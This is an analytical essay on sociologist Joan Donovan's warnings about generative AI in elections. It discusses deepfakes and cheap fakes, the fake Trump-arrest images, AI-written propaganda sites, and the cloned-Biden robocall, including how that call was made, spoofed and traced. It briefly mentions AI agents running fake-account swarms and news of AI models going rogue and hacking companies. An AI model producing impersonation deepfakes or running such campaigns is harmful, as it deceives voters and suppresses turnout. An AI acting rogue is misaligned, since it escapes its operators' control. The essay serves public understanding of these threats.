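# Joan Donovan on generative AI, chatbots and synthetic media in elections

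## Donovan's research on manipulated media and the first AI image hoaxes

Joan Donovan is an American sociologist at Boston University who studies disinformation and media manipulation. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, she has warned in articles, interviews and talks that generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, makes it cheap to fake events, impersonate politicians and discourage people from voting. She has also called the technology feeble and overhyped, and she puts much of the blame for its misuse on the social media companies that carry the results. These views grew out of research on manipulated video from several years before ChatGPT.

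In *A peek inside the world of Joan Donovan*, a 2024 interview with Gibbons and Buckser for Boston University's news service, Donovan defined disinformation as "telling lies on purpose – usually to serve a political end". Misinformation is the same material when people pass it on without meaning to deceive. A false picture can be disinformation when a hoaxer makes it and misinformation when someone forwards it in good faith.

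Donovan earned a doctorate in sociology and science studies at the University of California, San Diego, and later led research on media manipulation at Data & Society, an independent research institute. She then directed the Technology and Social Change project at the Harvard Kennedy School, where she wrote *Meme Wars* with Emily Dreyfuss and Brian Friedberg. The book is about how right-wing conspiracy theories spread online. Boston University hired her as an assistant professor in 2023.

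Donovan and Harvard disagree about why she left. In a 248-page complaint that became public in December 2023, as Columbia Journalism Review reported, she alleged that the Kennedy School had targeted her and her team to protect donors with ties to Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram. The team had begun studying a trove of Facebook files in late 2021, and Bajak (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, noted that the school's actions coincided with a $500 million gift to Harvard from the foundation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Harvard denied the allegation. In a statement to Times Higher Education, the Kennedy School cited a long-standing rule that faculty members must lead its research projects, and Donovan was not on the faculty. The foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, denied any part in her departure. In a 2024 investigation by the Chronicle of Higher Education,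 eleven former members of the project said they had seen no evidence of pressure from Meta. Because of the dispute, some readers take Donovan's criticism of Meta as an insider's testimony and others as a grievance, but it doesn't settle whether the criticism is correct.

### Deepfakes and cheap fakes

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a person saying or doing something that never happened. The word first appeared on Reddit in 2017, alongside amateur videos that swapped one person's face for another's, and within two years predictions of an "information apocalypse" were appearing in the news. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a report for Data & Society, Paris and Donovan (2019) argued that the prediction was badly framed and that most deceptive video needs no AI. They used the term "cheap fakes" for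 media that mislead through simple means such as slowing, cutting or relabelling. Data & Society credits them with coining the term, but Chesney, Citron and Jurecic (2019) had used "cheapfakes" in the headline of *About That Pelosi Video* that May, some months before the report came out.

Paris and Donovan placed the techniques along a spectrum, which *Deepfakes* (Davis, Wiggins and Donovan, 2020), a Harvard factsheet for policymakers, presents as a table. The simplest techniques are presenting a genuine recording under a false description and hiring a lookalike. Changing the speed of a clip is slightly more sophisticated, followed by rotoscoping, an old film technique used here to lay one face over another, and lip-synching, which fits a voice recording from one occasion to video from another. Towards the far end, software maps a face onto someone else's body, mimics a real person's voice,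 or generates an original face and overlays it on the person in the video. According to the 2019 account, fewer people could use the more sophisticated techniques.

The best-known cheap fake of 2019 was made simply by slowing a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. At a public event on 22 May, Pelosi said that President Trump's refusal to cooperate with congressional investigations was tantamount to a "coverup". The Washington Post's *Faked Nancy Pelosi videos, slowed to make her appear drunk* (2019) described the next day how the altered speech made her seem to be slurring drunkenly. The website Politics WatchDog had posted a three-minute version on Facebook on the day of the speech. By Memorial Day, five days later, it had 2.8 million views, according to PolitiFact, one of the organisations that debunked it. The speaker and the occasion were real, and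 anyone with the original recording could hear the difference.

Other cheap fakes leave the recording untouched. Paris and Donovan describe how manipulators in rural India misidentified the time and events of a video to support false claims of child kidnapping and motivate violence. Forensic analysis can detect little in such cases because there are "no pixels out of order".

In written testimony to Congress in January 2020, *Statement of Joan Donovan, PhD*, Donovan called cheap fakes "a wider threat" than deepfakes. She cited a recent clip of Joe Biden, cut so that he seemed to endorse a white supremacist talking point. The platforms refused to remove it because the footage was genuine, and millions of people saw it. Facebook had announced a ban on deceptive deepfakes that week. Jan Schakowsky, who chaired the hearing, objected that the ban would have done nothing about the Pelosi video,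 according to the record in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Americans at Risk* (2021). Donovan's argument was sound, because a rule against one tool does not stop deceptions made with others. Her testimony also cited an estimate that 96% of deepfakes were pornography, mostly targeting women, which suggests that election deepfakes were still largely a predicted problem in 2019.

### Who vouches for a recording

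In their 2019 report *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Paris and Donovan argue that a recording proves nothing by itself and that it takes "social work" to turn media into evidence. Someone has to establish where the recording came from, someone with standing has to interpret it, and a court or newsroom has to accept the interpretation. The abstract therefore says that the truth of audiovisual content "has never been stable".

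The argument is also political, though Donovan's later, shorter pieces mostly leave this out. When a new medium unsettles people, institutions turn to experts to say what is real, and experts who work for powerful people make those people more powerful, regardless of what the camera recorded. Paris and Donovan expected women, people of colour and LGBTQ people to suffer most from this because they have little say over what counts as true. Better detection software alone would not help them much, so Paris and Donovan also ask in the report that the people most at risk have influence over public media systems.

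In January 2024, Donovan wrote in The Conversation about a robocall (an automated call that plays a message to many people) that used a clone of Biden's voice. She wrote that whether people believe a deepfake depends on where they come across it and who shares it. Without a confirmed source, she added, a deepfake "will never pass muster in a courtroom".

*Deepest Fakes*, a law review article by Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), describes deepfakes as an obvious challenge to courts, which give recordings an important role. A witness who vouches for a recording can also lie. Philosophers have noticed that witnesses stay honest partly because a recording might exist, so if recordings lose their force, the people who vouch for them may become less reliable too.

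The argument from context is also open to abuse. If no recording is proof on its own, a politician can dismiss a genuine one, and the benefit of doing so is called the liar's dividend. Davis and colleagues recall that Donald Trump acknowledged the "Access Hollywood" tape as authentic when it came out in 2016, but later claimed that somebody had manipulated the audio.

None of this gives much reason to prefer software as the safeguard. Wilde (2025) concludes in *Pyrite or Panic?*, much as Donovan does, that the safeguards worth improving are institutional rather than digital. That seems right for national politics, where reporters can usually find out within hours whether a famous person did something. Institutional safeguards offer less to someone whose face appears in a fake that no newsroom will investigate.

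### What had changed by 2023

According to Davis and colleagues, the most popular way to make a deepfake in 2020 was a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design first published in 2014. In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, produces an image, and a second, the discriminator, which is trained on real pictures, scores it from zero (probably fake) to one (probably real). The generator adjusts after each score until the discriminator can no longer tell its images from real ones.

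In the 2024 article, Donovan mistakenly described GANs as "what most people today think of as AI". A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and then gets further training in how to answer users. Most current image generators use diffusion rather than GANs. Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture that fits the user's request remains. The mistake doesn't affect the argument from context, which doesn't depend on how a fake was made, but it is a reason to look elsewhere for technical detail.

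The change of method matters more for another claim in the 2019 report, that deepfakes were the way to deceive least accessible to the public. Face-swapping tools then had to be trained on many pictures, for example hundreds of images of one celebrity. Davis and colleagues already thought in 2020 that people without technical skill could make deepfakes, and by early 2023 anyone using an image generator could make a picture just by typing a sentence. The least accessible end of Paris and Donovan's spectrum had become about as accessible as the other end.

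### The pictures of Trump's arrest

On Saturday 18 March 2023 Trump announced that he expected to be arrested the following Tuesday over a hush-money payment to the adult film star Stormy Daniels. Within hours a Twitter user posted "exclusive photos" of an FBI raid on Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida resort. The Daily Beast's *People Are Already Making Deepfake Videos of Trump’s Arrest* (2023) described agents in riot gear running beneath gold chandeliers, one with a pixelated face and another with fingers like a dog's paws. The same account had earlier posted a computer-generated image of Biden with goat horns at an occult ritual. Fake pictures of agents dragging Trump towards a police van spread from Twitter to the forum 4chan and to YouTube, where "breaking news" channels used them as thumbnails.

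The most widely shared set came from Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, who did not intend to deceive anyone. He was trying out a new version of the image generator Midjourney, and he added the words "news footage" to his descriptions of dramatic scenes so that the results would look like screenshots from a broadcast. Higgins said in his Twitter thread that AI had made the pictures. Other people reposted them without that information, and Lajka and Marcelo (2023), in *Fake AI images of Putin, Trump being arrested spread online*, found an Instagram post that presented some of them as genuine and had more than 79,000 likes. Twitter users attached corrective notes to some of the posts, and fact-checkers working with Meta labelled some of the images false or missing context. Higgins lost access to Midjourney's server.

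Donovan told The Daily Beast that this was a new form of "anticipatory disinformation", in which people turn a rumour into reality by creating media of events that never happened. This was hard to do with the cheap fakes of 2019, since a slowed clip requires footage of a real speech. With a generator, people can create footage of an expected event while audiences are still waiting for it. Relabelled old film can sometimes serve the same purpose, but there was none of police wrestling a former president to the ground.

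Few people seem to have believed the pictures, though. Trump's opponents were cheering the idea of an arrest and his supporters were rallying around him, but people could do either without believing it had happened. One YouTube viewer who clicked on a thumbnail complained of clickbait. Higgins's own images had obvious flaws, including one that showed Trump wearing a police utility belt. The 79,000 likes are the best evidence that people were fooled, but they are weak evidence because people like pictures for many reasons. Trump was also watched too closely for a hoax about him to last long. He surrendered to a court in Manhattan on 4 April, without a struggle.

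The episode supports Donovan's point about cost and speed better than her remark that such tools are "very useful for hoaxing the public". It also fits the 2019 argument rather well, because an image that was a harmless demonstration in Higgins's thread became a false report on Instagram without being altered. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told Lajka and Marcelo he thought such images add noise during a crisis and make people more cynical about everything they see. Davis and colleagues had argued in 2020 that media hype about deepfakes was contributing to the loss of trust, even though most deepfakes would not fool the average viewer.

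By 2024 Donovan was paying attention to images that hardly seem meant to be believed. In the interview with Gibbons and Buckser, she called AI pictures of children holding cats in the rubble of Gaza a "particularly strange" case. The pictures showed no blood, and Donovan found them sentimental and closer to propaganda, made so that people would "feel a certain way" about the news they were taking in.

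Later research suggests that this was worth noticing. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) draws on interviews with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, and with fact-checkers, influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India. The researchers found that deception was neither the main purpose nor the main effect of AI propaganda. The Indian creators wanted to persuade, and they often made their use of AI obvious, partly to lower their legal and reputational risk. People who make propaganda have some reason to tell an interviewer that they never meant to fool anyone, so their account calls for some caution. But if it is roughly right, a "made with AI" label will do little against such pictures, since many of the people sharing them already know that AI made them.

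## Chatbots, truth and the mass production of false text

The people who made the fake pictures of Trump's arrest still had to think up and describe each scene. A chatbot can take over more of that work. Donovan discussed this prospect in October 2023 with the Nieman Fellows, a group of journalists studying at Harvard, and Nieman Reports (2024) published excerpts. The radio presenter Lily Jamali also interviewed her on 4 March 2024 for Marketplace's *Spotting tech-driven disinformation isn’t getting easier* (2024). Donovan argued both times that chatbots are bad at a reporter's job, and she warned in the Marketplace interview that they could do much of a propagandist's work.

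### Likely words and true sentences

Donovan's argument starts from how a large language model makes a sentence. Suppose the text so far is "At sea level, water boils at 100 degrees". The model gives every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every fragment of a word) a probability of coming next. In an invented example, "Celsius" might get 95%, "centigrade" 2% and "Fahrenheit" 1%. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats.

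In training, the model gets a penalty for each word of a real text, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. The penalty is about 0.05 if the writer put "Celsius" and about 4.6 if the writer put "Fahrenheit". It depends only on that probability, whether or not the writer was right. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty over a huge amount of text.

Donovan told the fellows that this method produces "common sentences", and that nobody arrives at the truth by predicting the next word. She called truth "a human process" that needs an advocate, much as she and Paris had argued in 2019 that people have to vouch for a recording before it counts as evidence. She said on Marketplace that people can invent a thermometer to measure when water boils, but that a model trained on Reddit and Wikipedia has no "parameters for the truth" and that such systems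 therefore have "no relationship to the truth".

During training, a model is penalised less for repeating a common mistake than for correcting it. If someone asks when the polls close in a small town, a model without access to local information may confidently give the usual hour for the region and be wrong. What a model learns also depends on who wrote its training text. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. Further training on that material made openly available models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders.

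But "no relationship" is too strong. People who write about boiling water mostly get the temperature right, so a model that predicts their sentences well will mostly get it right too. The relationship is indirect, and its quality depends on the subject. "Common sentences" is also a little misleading, because each probability depends on all the preceding text, and an unusual question can produce a sentence nobody has written. Developers also train chatbots further after the prediction stage, partly on tasks with answers a computer can check, and connect them to search engines.

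The thermometer example helps Donovan's case less than she seems to have thought. A thermometer has no interest in the truth either, but people trust it because somebody compared its readings with known temperatures. They can test a chatbot's answers against known facts in the same way.

In some fields, a machine can even do the checking. Language models can write mathematical proofs that can be tested by a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It therefore doesn't matter that a model wrote the proof by predicting text. People still have to decide what is worth proving and whether the formal statement means what they intended.

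Donovan's inference is weakest in mathematics, where programs can check proofs, and strongest in news, the subject she was discussing with journalists. No program can work out from first principles what a candidate said at a rally, and chatbots still give false answers about news. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a fake video about a Senate candidate before the November 2026 midterms.

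### A feeble technology in search of customers

In the Nieman talk Donovan called AI "such a feeble technology". She said it could help with a letter of resignation or recommendation, but that people who used it in newsrooms had told her they spent more time correcting it than it saved them. This evidence was second-hand, though believable for 2023.

On Marketplace, Donovan doubted that there was "a groundswell of customers that want poorly written essays" and fantastical images. When Jamali said that tens of millions of people were apparently using chatbots, she answered that they might only be trying something new. The products reminded her of early social media, when companies built tools "in search of a consumer". She qualified her doubt by saying that if people were still using chatbots in a year, and the companies had found a business model that made sense, "that'll be one thing".

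These doubts about demand and ability are now out of date. More than a billion people use AI, and it can write proofs that pass a proof checker. The remark about poor writing was doubtful even at the time. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people in five countries could not tell tweets by GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, from tweets by real users. They were also slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had written them.

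Donovan thought that fears of an AI takeover were adding to the hype. She said the idea that AI will learn to run itself and destroy humanity makes people think of the technology as "incredibly powerful", when it is "iterative" and grew out of years of people being online. She may well be right that a frightening story works as advertising, but that doesn't settle whether the fear is justified, and something that improves step by step can still become powerful. In September 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) mentioned, almost in passing, recent stories of AI models going rogue and hacking companies, which make it harder to treat the whole subject as hype.

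Donovan's one hope for the technology was that it might help people find local news. She imagined a bot that would scan Facebook groups by location and pick out remarks worth following up, such as a post by someone who had heard at a city council meeting about plans for a new mall. A reporter would then interview that person. This fits her argument about truth rather well, since the software only finds the lead and a person does the checking. But local sources are easy to fake, and one Russian-linked operation has been putting large numbers of invented local newspapers online.

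### Can poor text do damage?

At the end of the Marketplace interview, Donovan warned that, at the current rate, nobody will need a human being to produce massive amounts of disinformation, because AI can "iterate on a particular pet theory". For example, someone with a false theory about voting machines could ask for five hundred versions of it, each for a different town, and post them without reading them.

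Donovan had called the technology feeble a few months earlier, but the faults she described matter much more to a newsroom than to a propagandist. An editor has to spend time checking every sentence that a chatbot writes, while a propagandist can skip this step. The text doesn't need to be good if the aim is to fill a feed until people can't find anything else in it. In *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI’s impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (a separate study from the interviews in Taiwan and India), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) similarly say that a campaign doesn't need to seem credible if its only aim is to "flood" conversations.

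DC Weekly was a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news outlet and invented its journalists. Its operators had been copying articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT almost word for word. On about 20 September 2023, some weeks before Donovan's Nieman talk, they began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many from Fox News and Russian state media, with a chosen slant. They also used AI to score possible stories for importance. They mistakenly published some of the model's notes, including one that described the article as favouring Republicans and Trump.

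Daily output rose to 2.4 times what it had been in the site's busier months before AI, even though the model the operators used was already old. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else in the operation changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that AI contributed to the increase. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones.

The rewritten articles seem to have served mostly to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper, so that a few carefully invented stories would appear to have a respectable source. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one of these stories, which claimed that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Donovan had pictured AI multiplying the false theory itself, but here it mainly multiplied the ordinary news around it.

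Other operations were much clumsier. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine influence operations (organised and usually concealed campaigns to sway opinion) in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika. They found that AI had made the operations faster and larger, but the quality stayed low and few genuine users responded. CopyCop, the Russia-linked operation with the invented local newspapers, set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and sometimes left its AI prompts in the articles. A Chinese network that disguised articles from the state broadcaster CGTN left the CGTN logo on some of the pictures. Shadow Play, a group of YouTube channels promoting China, collected 120 million views, but some of its videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

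This is good evidence for Donovan's combination of views, but researchers catch careless operations more easily than careful ones, so a collection of exposed campaigns will tend to make the whole field look incompetent. The mistakes may also reflect the operators' lack of effort more than the models' limits.

By the autumn of 2026 some operators were taking more care. In October OpenAI exposed an Iran-based operation that had invented seven authors and tried to place almost 100 articles in online publications. The operators used ChatGPT to revise their English, and Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, reports that one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", got a column into a small Florida newspaper. Another operation built a fake research institute with experts and an index of national sovereignty. It used AI to promote the institute in several languages without the errors that used to give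 such campaigns away, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, though its reach was modest. A hundred articles is a small number, and these operators used AI to get past editors and look respectable, which takes better writing than Donovan thought the technology could produce.

Renée DiResta, who studied influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, now thinks that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), written for Lawfare, she leaves open whether these campaigns change public opinion. She gives an older reason for doubt in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026). Before the 2022 US midterms and the release of ChatGPT, six fake networks linked to China and Iran posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, about 84%, got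 no likes. Propagandists were already producing more text than people wanted to read, so it isn't clear that making text easier to produce would help them.

*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, two of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, about a Russian campaign that found an audience for its false stories. They followed 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance, which the campaign had placed online and then spread through influencers. Each story contained a word that people hardly ever used about Zelenskyy, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts on X that mentioned both. In the week after a story appeared, it made up about 8% of all talk about him on average.

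That is a large share for a lie, even though the count presumably includes people who mocked or corrected the story. It supports the idea that propaganda can work by changing the subject, whether or not anyone believes it. But the campaign did this with 11 stories and a network of influencers, which a machine that produces thousands of variations doesn't supply.

### Agents and swarms

Donovan predicted that people would no longer have to write each item, and software can now do other parts of the work too. A September 2026 New York Times investigation, which ChinaTechNews carried as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), described campaigns in which Iran, China and two Israeli companies used AI agents, programs that can operate other software and complete tasks on their own. The operators built the agents on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of agents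 opened fake accounts, posted on politics and coordinated their messages with little human involvement. American officials and researchers called the campaigns crude, but nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, many of which posed as ordinary Americans in big cities.

One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, denies that it was trying to influence anyone. According to The Jerusalem Post, its co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts for defensive research and given them to agents, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful. Sellek had good reason to play the matter down, but his version illustrates how an operator can own thousands of accounts and still struggle to get attention.

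Schroeder and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous "AI swarms" running influence operations at scale. They define a swarm as several AI agents that keep lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to how people respond and pursue a common aim with some independence. A large volume of AI text doesn't qualify, and neither do fake accounts that repost central messages on a schedule.

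Schroeder and colleagues describe four levels of AI use. At the first, people use AI to write, translate or vary their messages. The second adds sets of fake personas that people still direct. At the third, agents change their messages or targets based on the response, under less supervision. At the fourth, which they treat as speculative, the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The campaigns reported in the New York Times probably fall near the middle. Agents that open accounts and coordinate posts do more than help people write, but the published descriptions give little evidence of how well they adapted to their readers.

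Donovan's warning depends only on the lowest of these levels. A person with a chatbot can already produce more versions of a pet theory than anyone could write by hand, and DC Weekly's operators were working in much this way before she gave the interview. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations to come before fully autonomous ones, with AI supplying volume and translation while people contribute local knowledge, judgement and already trusted accounts.

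## The fake Biden robocall and what Donovan asked of companies and governments

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice dismissed a supposed Republican scheme as "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's, and told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", though people who vote in a primary can vote again in November. The Brennan Center, in *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), described the call as the first known use at significant scale of voice cloning, which uses recordings of a person to make new speech in their voice, to deter Americans from voting.

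Biden stayed off the ballot in New Hampshire after his party took away the state's traditional early place in the primary calendar. Supporters there were asking people to write in his name, so the fake Biden robocall was discouraging votes for him.

### Making and tracing the call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the call. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied any involvement. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, later obtained Kramer's emails. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer sent a script at 8:57 on Saturday morning to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI, a New Orleans street magician named Paul Carpenter. By 10:13 Carpenter had sent back two versions made with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs.

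Carpenter told NBC News that the job cost him $1 and took less than 20 minutes. He told CNN that the process takes "five minutes, ten tops". Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

Kramer wanted a New Hampshire number to appear on people's phones because people are more likely to answer a local call. He picked the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run the write-in campaign. He then gave the recording, the number and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a company that makes automated calls.

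The company's records show 9,581 calls, which is the best figure available. Kramer told investigators he had sent the message to 5,000 people. The call-monitoring service Nomorobo estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 calls, according to the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office in *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). NHPR's *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden back to Texas* (2024) put the number of people reached at roughly 20,000.

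Kramer wrongly assured Carpenter that nobody could trace the calls because the number was false. A false number changes what appears on the screen, but each phone company that handles a call still records which company or customer passed it on. An industry group used these records to trace the calls to Lingo Telecom, which had put many of them on the network, and Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation of Texas. The attorney general named both companies on 6 February. Life's response to a subpoena, dated the next day, identified Kramer as the client. The public learned his name on 23 February, when Carpenter went to NBC News, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

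Kramer said he had done it to warn the country about AI. In an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2024) published, he called it a New Year's resolution and said he had planned to keep quiet until after the South Carolina primary. This is hard to reconcile with Carpenter's account that someone asked him to delete the emails showing Kramer's involvement, though Kramer may have wanted to choose when to confess.

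### Donovan's two articles

Donovan's first article about the call appeared in The Conversation on the day of the primary, when the public still didn't know who was behind it. She worried about what she called "impersonation as a service", meaning websites where a user picks a public figure from a menu, types a script and receives a deepfake. In March she told Marketplace that about a dozen companies offered this. She wrote that the results usually looked choppy and stilted, but that a phone call has no picture to give the fake away, and over the phone the voice becomes "very believable".

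The New Hampshire case supports her point about skill fairly well. Kramer still hired someone, but he paid only $150 on a Saturday morning, so the skill isn't scarce. The rest of the operation used methods older than generative AI. In 2020, robocalls in Texas gave people a primary date that was one day late, without imitating a president's voice. Donovan acknowledged that in many ways the New Hampshire call raised the same problems as other disinformation. Cloning mainly added authority. Kramer told investigators that a known politician's AI voice brings a "tremendous jump" in responses to polls, though he is not a neutral witness.

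Donovan also argued that such campaigns are hard to counter because finding the source means following metadata, such as when and where someone sent a message. She complained that many large technology companies had closed the interfaces through which researchers collected social media data, and had laid off their trust and safety teams. These changes matter a great deal for a deepfake on Facebook or X, where the platform holds most of the evidence, but they mattered little for the robocall, because phone companies keep records and investigators had an established way to get them.

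In February The Conversation published an updated version that added the names of the two Texas companies and an FCC ruling on AI voices. Donovan still expected more such campaigns, "even though these calls are now explicitly illegal".

Both versions of the article include the claim that deepfake robocalls make it "virtually impossible to tell facts from fakes", but this one was quickly identified as fake. Kramer had ordered the calls to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening. At about 6:17, a man who had just received one rang the number on his screen and reached the former party chair, who knew nothing about it. The former chair had received ten more calls by about eight o'clock and reported the problem to the attorney general's office the next morning. That same day, before the polls opened on Tuesday, the White House confirmed that the message was fake and national news organisations covered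 it. Donovan also described the call as an apparent deepfake in the same article.

So the claim is wrong about this call, at least for anyone who followed the news. Three voters who later sued Kramer had all recognised the fake and voted, according to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). But people who join a lawsuit alongside the League of Women Voters probably pay more attention to politics than most. One woman told the former chair that President Biden had called her, which suggests that she believed it. There is no good estimate of how many people stayed at home, although The American Prospect judged in 2026 that the call had "limited impact".

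The robocall was exposed quickly partly because Kramer had used the number of someone who was bound to object and the White House could answer for Biden within a day. A fake about a school board candidate, sent from an out-of-service number the night before the vote, might well go unexposed until the polls closed. Donovan would have been right to make the narrower claim that a familiar voice on the phone no longer shows who is speaking.

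### Her requests

Donovan asked federal and state authorities to investigate "vigorously" when people use technology to suppress turnout. Most of her other requests were for social media companies. She wanted them to design their feeds to favour what she called TALK, "timely, accurate, local knowledge", over disruption and divisiveness. On Marketplace she noted that companies had promised to label AI content and remove some of it, but she called for a board to oversee them and set penalties when people get disinformation into the mainstream. She didn't say who would appoint the board, or whether the penalties would apply to the companies or the people spreading the material.

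She also described disinformation as a problem of "true costs", meaning the money and work that journalists spend cleaning up after it. Economists call a cost that falls on other people, such as pollution, an externality. In the robocall case, Carpenter spent a dollar on the recording, while the former party chair spent an evening and the whole of the next day correcting it, and the League diverted staff and money to reassuring voters. Donovan never worked out how to measure such costs or how a platform should pay them.

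Donovan asked very little of the companies that make the tools, beyond her general complaint that pledges to label AI content were not enough. This is strange given how much she wrote about impersonation as a service. ElevenLabs was in a better position than any platform to stop the recording, since it could have refused to clone a sitting president's voice. It deactivated the account afterwards. In letters to technology companies in March 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked AI companies to mark what their products make and look for impersonation campaigns that use them. He separately asked platforms to screen uploads and keep a public database of fakes that break their rules (Warner, 2026).

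### Fines, a trial and a lawsuit

The authorities did investigate. On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that cloned voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts robocalls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Donovan's phrase "explicitly illegal" makes the ruling sound broader than it was. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem*, welcomed the ruling but objected that the act applies only "in limited measure" to election calls and generally exempts non-commercial ones. The Brennan Center noted that political callers could still use a cloned voice to call landlines without consent, and that people over 65 are especially likely to have one. The ruling also changed little for cases like Kramer's, because the act already covered recorded messages like his.

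The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls its staff had checked, then doubled the total because of the seriousness of his conduct. When the FCC first proposed the fine, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Two FCC Actions on AI* that it was based on the false caller ID and not on the AI voice.

Kramer said he wouldn't pay the FCC fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that FCC fines are not binding until the Justice Department wins a jury trial, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The department has until September 2029, five years from the date of the order, to sue Kramer. Until then he can ignore the fine without owing interest.

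New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him of all of them in June 2025. His lawyers called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. They also said he had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden had not declared himself one and the message never gave Biden's name (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The verdict shows that a prosecutor can lose even when the defendant admits making the calls. But these arguments depend on the odd circumstances of that primary, so the acquittal doesn't establish that a similar call would be lawful elsewhere.

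The League of Women Voters and the three voters did better in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower. In October 2025, a magistrate judge recommended awarding each voter $7,500. The court then ruled for the plaintiffs on all four claims and barred Kramer from sending deceptive AI robocalls in any US election, according to the League of Women Voters. Kramer never appeared to contest the claims. Courts disagree on whether private citizens can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that forbids intimidating voters, and the judge assumed, without deciding, that they can.

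Lingo, a phone company, agreed to pay $1 million and to check more carefully who its customers were, after the FCC accused it of failing to verify caller ID properly. The FCC had also told other carriers that they could block Lingo's traffic if the company didn't act within 48 hours. This was the outcome closest to Donovan's idea of true costs. Social media companies face nothing similar in the United States, where Section 230, a 1996 law, shields them from liability for most of what their users post.

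### Pledges, platforms and state laws

On 16 February 2024, technology companies announced an accord on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference. The conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists eight commitments, including detecting deceptive AI content and telling the public how the companies deal with it. The 27 companies that eventually signed included Meta, X, OpenAI and ElevenLabs. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) noted that the companies did not say how anyone would enforce the commitments.

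A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared the companies' promises with their own reports. It found that 85% of the signers had given some information to Senator Warner, but fewer than half had sent a progress report for the accord's website. On average, the reports covered about two-thirds of the commitments, and outsiders often had no way to check whether they were true. The paper proposed that signers of any future accord pay for independent audits overseen by a board of experts. This is close to what Donovan wanted, though the board would have no power to impose penalties.

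The accord covered only the 2024 elections. In June 2026, companies were still being asked to commit to it for future elections, in an open letter on the website of Verified Voting, an election security group. Some companies had made their own plans by then. Bernard (2026) reported in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that OpenAI and Google were adding invisible watermarks to the media their products make, although a determined user can remove them. Elon Musk's company xAI had no clear election policy.

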